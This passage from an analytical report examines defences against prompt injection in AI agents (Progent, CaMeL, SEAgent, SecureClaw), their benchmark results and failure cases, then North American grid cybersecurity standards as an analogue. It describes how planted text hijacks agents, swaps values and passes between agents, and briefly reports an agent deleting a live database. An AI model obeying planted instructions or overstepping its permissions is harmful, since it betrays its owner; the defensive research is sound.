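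Simple yes-or-no permissions are weaker still. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system permits outgoing email at all, a hijacked agent can send sensitive data in a message that looks ordinary. Detailed rules can do much better when their author knows the tools and tasks in advance. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), a set of simulated attacks on agents, Shi and colleagues' hand-written rules stopped every attack. But they could study the benchmark's tools and tasks first, and an owner can't do that for tasks that haven't come up yet. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls writing such rules by hand error-prone.

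A permission can also expire. In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing long-lived credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, with ones that expire when the job is done. For high-impact actions, they recommend *just-in-time* credentials, which software issues only when the agent needs them. The guidance gives no test results, but the benefit against theft is easy to estimate. If the agent opens the door for two visits a week and each credential lasts ten minutes, a valid credential exists for 20 of the week's 10,080 minutes. Someone who steals one and tries it at a random time has about one chance in 500 of getting in. However, a hijacked agent can simply request a new credential, and in the burglar's case the software would issue one at eleven o'clock.

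*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) limits each permission to a single request. When its agent proposes sending an invoice to an approver, software outside the model records the recipient, the document and its version, the user and the session. A policy engine approves that exact record. Only a separate program, the executor, can send the email, and it first checks that the request still matches the record and that nobody has used the approval before. If a hijacked agent changes the recipient after approval, the executor rejects the request.

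They tested this on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks that includes planted text meant to hijack the agent. The success rate across 629 attacks fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, while the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 70% to 61%. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that the method still fails when a policy is too coarse and allows an action on the wrong object or for the wrong person. An approval for the door at eleven would have the same weakness.

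### Rules written for each task

In Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, a language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. It writes these rules before the agent reads any outside data. Ordinary software then blocks any call that no rule allows.

The rules change as the agent gets more information. Once the plumber has named a time, the model might replace "unlock between 8 am and 6 pm" with "unlock at eleven". A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the new rules with the old. The new rules take effect at once unless they allow something the old ones didn't, in which case someone has to approve them. Planted text could cause the model to add the back door, but the solver would still classify this change as an expansion.

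Without Progent, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 1.0% when the agent used it. On ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents lost little or no useful work on either set of tests. On AgentDojo, the rules written at the start of each task cut the rate to 2.5% without any updates, so about 94% of the attacks that had worked seem to have relied on permissions the task didn't need. This measure is indirect and comes from simulated tasks, but it suggests that agents with access to all their tools have many permissions they don't need.

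The 1.0% figure also comes from a fairly severe test, because Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. With a person reviewing the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. The researchers assumed that this reviewer was alert to security, though, and most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command.

Only 6% of rule updates needed approval. If an agent handles 40 tasks a day with five updates each, its owner gets 12 requests a day, which is tolerable. A company with 200 such agents gets 2,400 requests a day, which would take five eight-hour shifts to review at a minute each. This is far less work than approving every action, but it still grows in proportion to the number of agents.

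Progent assumes that the user's own request is honest. It also can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs, such as text that persuades an agent to prefer one seller's product. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks of this kind from their results because they only steered the agent to a different legitimate hotel. The burglar's email also stays within the task's permissions, but its outcome is worse.

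Results on AgentDojo may also understate how much defences reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on AgentDojo and on a new set of tasks that change as the agent works. An unprotected agent running on GPT-4o completed about half the tasks under attack on both sets. Most of the defended agents completed more than half on AgentDojo, but on the new tasks every defended agent built on GPT-4o completed far fewer than the unprotected one. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but 53% of the new ones, and the share of attacks that succeeded against it rose from 1.9% to 9.0%. People want agents largely for errands that change partway through, so the lower figures are probably closer to what an owner would see.

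### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, separates the user's instructions from everything the agent reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL uses two language models. One sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short computer program. The other extracts facts from emails and web pages but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, labels each value with where it came from and who may see it, and checks those labels against the owner's policies before each action.

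For the plumber, the plan would be to read his message, extract the time, unlock the door at that time, and pay the bill. Text that says "also unlock the back door" has no effect, because the model that reads it can't add a step. But text in the message can still change the values that the existing steps use. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had added text with a different ID to that message. CaMeL wrote a correct plan, but the agent gave the attacker access.

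A policy could block this by refusing any door ID that comes from a message, but it would also refuse the daughter's. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found this trade-off when it reran CaMeL. With policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Turning policies on reduced that to zero, but the agent's usefulness collapsed.

Paying a bill shows why this is hard to fix. The user wants the document to set the amount and often the payee, so a false bill affects the agent in the same way as a real one. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independently built systems all fail on the same few cases, including a payment directed by a document, and suggests that defences of this kind have reached their limit on those cases. That seems right, because tracking where a value came from can't establish whether it is true.

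A newer version of CaMeL, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the entire plan before the agent uses any tool. It maps every state the plan could pass through and tests rules about the order of events, such as that nobody isolates a computer from the network without approval. An owner could require that every unlocking is followed by a locking, which CaMeL's checks on single actions can't naturally express. Because the map simplifies loops, the check sometimes blocks safe plans.

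*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. In one test, a coordinating agent was asked to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. It got the records from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent. All three agents ran CaMeL. Neither the database agent nor the coordinator followed an instruction planted in the database, but the coordinator included it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats such requests as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

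This matters for anyone who divides devices among several agents to limit the damage one of them can do. In the household, an email agent's summary would become the door agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues solve this by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels. Across their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately and 0.0% with the separate channels. That last gap was small on average, but an attacker who knew about it could target it. The separate channels also made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was smaller with stronger models.

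CaMeL works best with tools that have clear names and inputs. Many devices have only an app with buttons, so the agent has to operate a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the method to such agents and added a check that compares different views of the screen. Together, these changes meant the models processed 6.57 times as much text as an unprotected agent. Attackers still got past the check by altering the pixels of an image.

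### Rules by class of consequence

*Mandatory access control* means central rules that individual programs and users cannot override. Ji and colleagues' version, SEAgent, gives every tool five labels: whether it acts on something local, external or physical; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the action is; whether its output is trustworthy; and whether that output is private. SEAgent also records which tools and agents have passed information to which others. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive action that changes something if unfiltered outside information led to it. Three other rules cover private data leaving by email, planted text in reference databases, and untrusted agents.

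With these four rules, no attack succeeded on a set of tests with 80 tools or on AgentDojo, which has 74 tools. On AgentDojo, 39% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. The rules name almost no individual tools, so they would apply to a new tool as soon as someone labelled it.

The loss of usefulness is less certain. In one test, SEAgent got 68.3% of tool calls right, compared with 73.0% for an unprotected agent. In another, it wrongly blocked about 5% of tasks that used three or more tools and none of the simpler ones. But Ji and colleagues measured usefulness and resistance to attacks on different sets of tasks. They don't report how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the same rules would block, and many of AgentDojo's tasks begin with reading an email or a web page.

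SEAgent would stop both the plumber and the burglar, because email is unfiltered outside information and unlocking a door is a sensitive physical action. The owner could change the rule to require her approval instead. She could then refuse, allow the action once, or choose "Always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent exception. If she chose the last option to save time, later emails could unlock her door without her approval.

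SEAgent also assumes that its tools come from a trusted supplier and that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them. It might still stop an agent that oversteps without an attacker, but only if outside information is involved. No outside information was involved when Replit's agent deleted a live database.

### Permissions that outlive their purpose

Scopes that start out narrow tend to widen. In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, the organisation reviews the procurement agent's permissions only at the start, but other agents later come to rely on its output and trust whatever it does. By the time an attacker compromises a minor tool, the procurement agent has much more power than the organisation approved, although its own list of permissions may not have changed.

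In the guidance's second example, an agent relies on outdated approvals. A customer-support agent gets broad access when it starts up and saves the result of each permission check. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps using the saved results instead of checking each request again. The attacker reaches account functions and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of checking every access was meant to prevent this.

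Permission lists also grow because people notice when an agent lacks access but not when it has too much. Suppose an agent starts with three inputs and three actions, and every quarter its operator adds one of each for a new job and removes nothing. After two years it has 11 of each, and the number of input-to-action pairs has grown from 9 to 121. If the operator removed an old input and action whenever a job ended, the number would still be 9. This accumulation can therefore produce the quadratic growth that premise 2 requires, even when no single job needs more than a few connections.

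Excess permissions were a problem in home automation before AI agents were introduced. In 2016, Earlence Fernandes, Jaeyeon Jung and Atul Prakash examined 499 apps for SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform. More than half had access to device functions they didn't need, because the platform's permissions were too coarse. For example, an app that only had to lock a door could also unlock it, and even careful owners couldn't prevent this because the platform offered no permission for locking alone. The researchers also built an app that appeared to monitor batteries and used it to steal a lock's PIN codes.

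Cloud accounts are no better. Microsoft reported in 2023 that the users and programs in the cloud systems it studied used only 1% of the permissions they held. Not all unused permissions are dangerous, and some exist for emergencies, but a figure that low suggests hardly anyone removes them. An agent that takes over an employee's account inherits all the permissions that have built up there. It is also more likely than the employee to try ones that nobody remembers granting, as the gym-booking assistant seems to have done.

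A permission with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it, rather than lasting until someone revokes it. The guidance recommends expiry dates for access that one agent delegates to another, and it advises operators to stop agents from changing their own privileges. However, agents sometimes stop working in the middle of a job because a permission has expired. Operators who get tired of this will be tempted to issue broader, longer-lasting permissions.

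### What grows with the number of devices

Separate rules for each device, such as a temperature range for the thermostat, are easy to understand, and their number grows linearly with the number of devices. But they don't specify what may trigger an action. If an owner with 24 devices wanted to decide whether each device's input should be allowed to influence each device's actions, she would have 576 decisions to make. With 600 devices, she would have 360,000.

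Sorting inputs and actions into classes avoids this. Suppose she uses three classes of input (plain numbers, text from people she knows and text from strangers) and three of action (those she can easily undo, those that cost money and those that could hurt someone). Nine rules then cover every combination, however many devices she has. She still needs two labels per device, which makes 48 labels for 24 devices and 1,200 for 600. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend sorting actions in a similar way, by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Makers could supply most labels, so a hundred identical lamps would need only one decision.

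The methods differ in what they ask of people as a system grows.

| Method | Work for each new device | Work for each new task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scope | Write its limits | None, unless the task needs more access |
| Short-lived credentials | Connect it to the software that issues them | Little, once someone has decided when to issue them |
| Progent | Describe the tool so that a model can write rules for it | Approve any expansion |
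| CaMeL | Decide which data its actions may use | Deal with plans that the policies block |
| SEAgent | Assign five labels | Answer requests, if the owner has set the rules to ask |

The simpler checks take little computing time; SEAgent's took three to six milliseconds. The work of labelling grows in proportion to the number of devices, which is manageable, but a wrong label does more damage than a wrong rule for one device. If someone labels a lock as low sensitivity, every untrusted input can reach it. With 80 tools and a 1% chance of a serious error in each tool's labels, the chance of at least one serious error is 55%. If the maker supplies the label, the same mistake appears in every home that has the lock, which is a common-mode failure.

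Least-privilege rules make an agent less useful as a task draws on more inputs, and the number of devices in the house matters less. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that nobody can yet trace which parts of a language model's output depend on which inputs, so a cautious system has to treat all the output as untrusted if any input is untrusted. If one input in ten is untrusted, a task that reads two inputs has a 19% chance of including an untrusted one, and a task that reads ten has a 65% chance. The system would then block or question most complicated tasks, which are the ones people most want to delegate.

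Exceptions are the drawback most likely to become unmanageable. Each "always allow" lets a particular input lead to a particular action, so the number of possible exceptions grows with the number of input-action pairs. An owner who answers every request with "always allow" will gradually replace nine clear rules with hundreds of forgotten exceptions.

Like a monitor that checks each action separately, class rules apply to one action at a time, so they would also miss a million car chargers switching on together. As with payment caps, someone who can see all the agents has to set limits on totals.

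Premise 5 is therefore too strong as a general claim. In these tests, restrictions stopped nearly all the attacks that needed more access than the task did, and with class rules, the effort to maintain those restrictions need not grow faster than the number of devices. The premise holds much better for agents that have to take serious actions based on what outsiders tell them, because the access they need for the job is also enough for the attack. The remaining danger depends mainly on how many such jobs people give to agents.

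Some of those jobs don't need an agent at the dangerous step. The owner could phone the plumber and give him a one-time code for the keypad on her door. The agent could still read his emails, warm the house and prepare his payment, but it wouldn't need permission to unlock anything. A burglar who had taken over the plumber's email account then couldn't trick the agent into opening the door.

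## What mandatory cybersecurity rules have done for the North American grid

Researchers have tested permission limits for AI agents mostly in short simulations, which can't show whether an organisation will maintain those limits for years while it adds equipment. North American power companies have a much longer record of restricting access to the computers that run the grid, as the mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection standards (NERC CIP) require. The first of these standards date from 2008, long before AI agents, but they are the closest thing to a historical test of whether oversight falls behind as connections multiply (premise 4) and whether restricting access can make up for it (premise 5).

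### Who writes the rules and what they require

NERC drafts the standards with teams of industry specialists, and the industry votes on each draft. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, then approves the draft or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to deal with a problem but doesn't write the standard itself. NERC and six regional organisations check that companies comply, and FERC can also audit companies and enforce the rules on its own. People who understand the equipment therefore write the standards, but the companies that pay for new controls have a lot of influence over how strict the rules are and how soon they take effect.

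Under the CIP-002 standard, each company sorts its grid computer systems into three tiers by how badly their loss or misuse could affect the grid. The high-impact tier covers systems at the largest control centres. The medium-impact tier covers systems at other important control centres, large power stations and major substations. All other systems covered by the standard are low impact. The standard generally applies at 100 kilovolts and above and excludes local distribution networks, so a home car charger is in none of the tiers. It also excludes systems whose failure or misuse would take more than 15 minutes to affect the grid.

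Most of the other standards apply only to the upper two tiers. For example, an engineer may want to change a setting at a medium-impact substation from her home. Under CIP-004, her employer must first check her identity and criminal record, train her, and record that her job requires this access. It must review the access regularly and cancel it within a day if she leaves. Under CIP-005, the substation's network has a boundary that blocks every connection that lacks a documented reason. She logs in to an intermediate computer with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone, and only that computer connects to the substation. CIP-007 requires her employer to turn off network services the substation's equipment doesn't need, look for new security patches every 35 days, and log who signs in.

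These rules apply Saltzer and Schroeder's principles by requiring companies to deny access by default and limit it to what a job needs. They offer much less protection against an intruder who is already inside. CIP-015 will require companies to monitor traffic inside their high-impact networks and many of their medium-impact ones, but the first deadline is in October 2028.

The rules require far fewer protections for a low-impact substation. Its owner must limit electronic access to what is necessary and have a plan for responding to incidents, but doesn't have to ask the engineer for a second proof of identity.

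### Why the stricter tiers cover less of the grid

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026) reviewed whether the standards still provide enough protection. It found that most of the grid's operational technology now lies outside the high and medium tiers, and that the share inside them is smaller than a decade ago and still shrinking. NERC concluded that the industry had changed faster than the standards.

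This can happen without anyone weakening a rule. If a 1,500 MW power station closes and 15 solar farms of 100 MW replace it, one medium-impact site becomes 15 low-impact ones. There are then more sites to protect, and each has fewer required controls. NERC adds that a large part of today's generation, and perhaps nearly all new generation, allows remote access. Outside companies that maintain or control the equipment have some of that access, and they don't have to register with NERC.

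This is the best historical evidence for premise 4, because connections multiplied while the share of equipment under strict rules fell. But it shows how much equipment the strict rules cover, not how much harm an attacker could do. The upper tiers still include the control centres that direct much of the grid, so the rules for those tiers protect more of the grid than their share of equipment suggests. Some companies also do more than the rules require.

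The rules for communications have a similar gap, because the CIP-012 standard covers data sent between control centres but not data sent between a control centre and a power station. That data often crosses lines leased from telephone companies, in old formats that lack encryption or any protection against replayed messages. NERC doesn't know how many companies encrypt it anyway. An attacker with access to those lines might be able to forge commands, much as researchers did in the smart home where the message broker accepted everything.

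### Nearly seven years to protect low-impact sites

An attacker who took over many low-impact sites at once could do far more damage than the tier's name implies. To reduce this risk, NERC wrote a new standard, CIP-003-11, which requires companies to verify the identity of remote users at low-impact sites, protect those users' passwords in transit, and detect malicious traffic entering or leaving the sites. The standard's history shows how quickly the rule-making process can respond to a danger that nearly everyone involved accepts.

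| Step | Date | Months since the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A NERC review team recommends the controls | October 2022 | 0 |
| NERC files the standard with FERC | December 2024 | 26 |
| FERC proposes to approve it | September 2025 | 35 |
| FERC approves it | March 2026 | 41 |
| Companies have to comply | Around mid-2029 | About 80 |

The last date assumes about three years of preparation after the order took effect in May 2026. FERC took 15 months and changed nothing in the standard, so drafting and preparation account for most of the time. Cost doesn't seem to be the main reason the process takes so long. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) estimates that a small company will spend about $34,000 to comply.

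Giving companies time is reasonable, since a rushed change to a power station's controls can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent. But the threat can change a great deal in three years. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR recently measured, they would grow about a thousandfold in that period, or about 32-fold at half that pace.

Versions of the rule also overlap. According to Reliamag's *NERC CIP Compliance Guide for Electric Utilities* (2026), CIP-003-9, which covers suppliers' remote access to low-impact sites, became enforceable on 1 April 2026. FERC had approved versions 10 and 11 less than two weeks earlier.

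Two individuals, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that CIP-003-11 was too weak. Haddad objected that companies would have to detect an intruder but not respond within any set time. He wanted response requirements, regional security centres, help for small utilities and an earlier start. Ravnitzky also wanted response deadlines, along with rules to stop intruders from moving from a low-impact system into a more important one and a study of how such attacks might unfold.

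FERC declined all of this. It said that companies with low-impact systems must already have incident response plans, that NERC planned to write guidance on improving them, and that the new controls would make it harder for intruders to move between systems. It saw no need for another study because NERC was already reviewing these risks, and it said a task force for small utilities was outside the scope of the decision.

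The existing requirement for a plan partly addresses Haddad's objection, but a plan without a deadline allows a slow response. A company whose software flags an intruder on Friday night has met the detection requirement, but it may still lose the substation if nobody looks until Monday.

Small utilities have since lost some outside help because CISA stopped offering six free cybersecurity assessments. In *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, Geller (2026) quotes the head of an industry coalition who blames "severe budget cuts". Rural cooperatives may now go without this work, though large utilities can pay consultants to do it.

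CIP-003-11 suggests a second proof of identity for remote users but doesn't require one. NERC calls this control one of the most effective available and recommended in January 2026 that it become mandatory at low-impact sites. A team began work on this in May, according to *CIP Roadmap*, a NERC presentation hosted by its Texas regional organisation (Buchanan, 2026). If the change takes as long as CIP-003-11 did, companies will have to comply in late 2032.

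### What the auditors found

FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) covers several companies that FERC staff audited in the year to September 2025. Most of their procedures met the requirements, but some companies had put a control centre in too low a tier. A centre that operates at least 1,500 MW of generation within one of the continent's main grids belongs in the medium tier, however small the individual generators are. Some companies had left small generators out of the total. In one example, the auditors describe more than 500 of them with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes (roughly equivalent to megawatts). They average about 3.4 megavolt-amperes each, so any one of them could fail unnoticed outside the area.

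The 1,500 MW rule is good because it counts everything that a single operator can switch off. Payment agents and car chargers need the same kind of limit. But the rule applies to each control centre separately. If ten companies each operate 1,400 MW through the same supplier's software, every centre is below the threshold, but a flaw in that software exposes 14,000 MW. FERC's auditors now seem to be looking at this problem. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that the next year's audits found affiliates and vendors controlling many generators. The same audits found new power plants running before their owners had registered them, so even the list of companies to supervise can be out of date.

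The 2025 audits also found companies that had handed security work to contractors without checking it. One contractor was supposed to close unnecessary openings in a firewall and never did. Another missed a required test of the system that controls access to doors. One company had contracted out most of its compliance programme and didn't oversee the contractor at all. The rules hold companies responsible for the work they contract out, but that helps only if they check the work.

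These audits covered few companies, so they are weak evidence of how common such failures are. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reports that five of the CIP standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025. About 1,673 US companies and public bodies are subject to the rules, so that is roughly one violation for every two of them. A violation can be as minor as a late review. Finding 800 of them suggests that people are checking, whereas nobody checks whether homeowners have granted an agent too much access.

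### One reported incident in 2025

Companies must report successful and attempted break-ins involving their high- and medium-impact systems. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) lists two reports in 2021, eight in 2022, three in 2023 and three in 2024. All 16 concerned attempts, and none met the definition of a full reportable incident. Companies filed one report in 2025, the fewest on record, according to RTO Insider's *NERC: Cyber Event Reports Continued Decline in 2025* (2026).

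The most favourable explanation is that the rules work. In one of the 2024 cases, someone tried and failed to log in to a medium-impact system through an intermediate computer of the kind CIP-005 requires. In another, a firewall blocked a foreign address that was scanning a control network. In the third, attackers guessing passwords locked about 20 employees out of their accounts and kept the help desk busy, but didn't get into any grid system. These cases count against premise 5, because access restrictions worked as NERC intended. They are weak evidence about skilled attackers, since all three attempts were fairly crude.

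Companies may also report few of the attempts they see. Sixteen reports in four years from 1,673 companies is about one per company every 400 years. Many of these companies have only low-impact systems, where the duty to report attempts doesn't apply, but if only a tenth were covered, the rate would still be about one per covered company every 40 years. The first of the 2024 cases was 20 alerts about failed logins. Failed logins are so common on systems connected to the internet that other companies must have seen similar ones and decided they didn't count.

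The rules leave that decision largely to the companies. NERC has been working on a clearer reporting threshold since 2022, but its *Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold Drafting Team Meeting* (2025) records specialists still debating what counts as an "attempt to compromise". Companies may also fail to recognise an attack. Control Global's *Why won’t NERC identify control system incidents as being cyber-related?* (2025) points out that a skilled attacker can make sabotage look like an equipment fault. An intruder already inside a network may also go unnoticed, since CIP-015 doesn't yet require companies to look for one.

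RTO Insider (2026) reports that Dragos found cyber threats rose worldwide in 2025, so attackers don't appear to be losing interest. The fall from eight reports to one therefore probably reflects what companies report more than how often they are attacked. The lack of a successful attack in the reports is more meaningful, because a large blackout would be hard for a company to hide.

### Whether the rules have prevented blackouts

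No one has shown how many outages the CIP standards have prevented, if any. The reliability rules for cold weather are easier to assess because severe cold returns often enough to compare one winter with another. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC and NERC credited better preparation and power transfers between regions with helping the grid avoid blackouts. Attacks capable of causing a blackout are too rare, and depend too much on the attacker's goals, for this kind of comparison.

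The next best test would be to compare the tiers. If attackers got into low-impact sites much more often than medium-impact ones, the stricter rules would probably be part of the reason. But companies don't have to report attempts on low-impact sites, so nobody has the figures. The attack on Polish wind and solar farms gives some idea of what they might show, since those farms had default logins and firewalls that required only a password.

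The standards have clearly changed what companies do. An attacker who reuses a stolen password should not be able to get into a high- or medium-impact system from outside with that password alone. For premise 5, the record suggests that restrictions work reasonably well where they apply. The larger problem is the growing amount of equipment they don't cover.

### How the rules would apply to an AI agent

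The industry does not yet see attacks on its AI tools as a priority. According to Buchanan, these attacks ranked 18th in a July 2025 NERC survey with 88 responses. Attacks through suppliers ranked first. NERC's own specialists put attacks on AI tools even lower, and they are 21st out of 22 on the final list.

These rankings are a poor guide to the danger from agents. The survey's example of an attack on AI tools was corrupted training data, not instructions planted for an agent to read. NERC also scored each risk partly on how often similar attacks had happened in the past decade, which favours old threats over new ones. It gave attacks on AI tools 2.25 out of 5 for likelihood and 3.33 for impact. NERC's published scores rise in proportion to likelihood, so raising 2.25 to 4, the figure for suppliers, would lift the score for these attacks from 4.5 to about 8 and put them around tenth. Their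 low rank therefore depends heavily on one judgment, made in 2025, about how likely they are. Forty-three respondents also indicated that the list of risks was tiringly long, which is a reason to trust the lower rankings less.

If a utility gave an AI agent the engineer's job at the substation, it would have to decide whose background to check under CIP-004. An agent has no criminal record to check, but the employee who instructs it might have one, as might staff at the AI company who can change how it works. The utility would have little chance of checking the AI company's staff. Ampyx Cyber reports that AI tools' access under this standard has already come up in FERC's 2026 audits. The requirements to review access regularly and cancel it promptly would suit agents well, because they would remove permissions that were no longer needed.

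CIP-005 would fit AI agents less well. NERC has defined interactive remote access as access that a person starts, excluding communication between systems, so an agent that connects on a schedule might count as a system and never have to give a second proof of identity. The boundary around the substation controls which computers can connect but doesn't check what influenced their commands. If an agent followed an instruction planted in a supplier's email, the command would arrive from an approved computer by an approved route. Monitoring under CIP-015 might catch a command that the agent had never sent before. It would work best for an agent with a short list of permitted commands, and poorly for one that does something different every day.

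The strictest barrier is CIP-010, which wasn't designed for AI. It requires a company to record exactly what software its high- and medium-impact systems run, and to verify new software before installing it. If an AI model runs on its provider's servers, the provider can update it at any time, and the utility can't inspect it. FERC found that cloud services in general pose the same problem, because NERC wrote the original standards before companies used them. The auditors think companies probably can't currently demonstrate compliance for security systems they run in the cloud. A utility could avoid much of this difficulty by running a fixed version of a model on its own computers.

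This barrier may not last. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a parallel "100-series" of standards that NERC is considering, with more flexible rules for cloud services and outside suppliers. Utilities have good reasons to want these standards, since cloud services can improve security monitoring and speed up recovery. But the standards could let agents that run on an AI company's servers into the upper tiers, unless NERC adds limits on what those agents may do.

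Low-impact sites can already use cloud services, so utilities will find it easiest to install agents where the fewest controls are required, which is also where most of the equipment now is. FERC's auditors found companies that had adopted cloud services for low-impact systems, then moved up to medium impact as they added equipment and could no longer show that they complied. The same could happen to companies that use agents, and a company that had built its operations around an agent would be reluctant to remove it.

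### Why most connected devices are harder to regulate

A regulator can keep a list of 1,673 companies, require each to keep records, and send auditors to read them. It can't do this for the owners of connected devices, because an inspector who spent one hour on each of a million homes would need about 500 working years. Utilities also employ engineers and can usually recover the cost of security from their customers, while households have neither advantage. If oversight fell behind on the grid, it will probably fall further behind among device owners under similar rules.

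Registration is expanding, but only to large users of power. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* describes a plan to register the owners and operators of big computing sites, with thresholds of 50 MW. No household will reach that threshold, but a company whose agents manage nearly 17,000 home chargers of 3 kW each controls as much demand. NERC acknowledges that chargers and the companies that coordinate small energy devices remain outside its mandatory minimum requirements, and recommends that it keep monitoring them for now.

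Rules for those companies would be much easier to enforce than rules for their customers. FERC's method of counting everything that one control centre operates could also apply to an AI company or a charger maker. With the same 1,500 MW threshold, a company would come under stricter rules once it could switch 500,000 chargers, whoever owned them. Few enough companies would reach that threshold for regulators to audit them.

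They could also act faster than utilities. A power company may have to visit hundreds of substations to install a new control, whereas DJI protected thousands of vacuum owners by changing its own servers. The technical work could therefore take much less time than the 80 months that CIP-003-11 is taking, though agreeing on the rules might take closer to that long.
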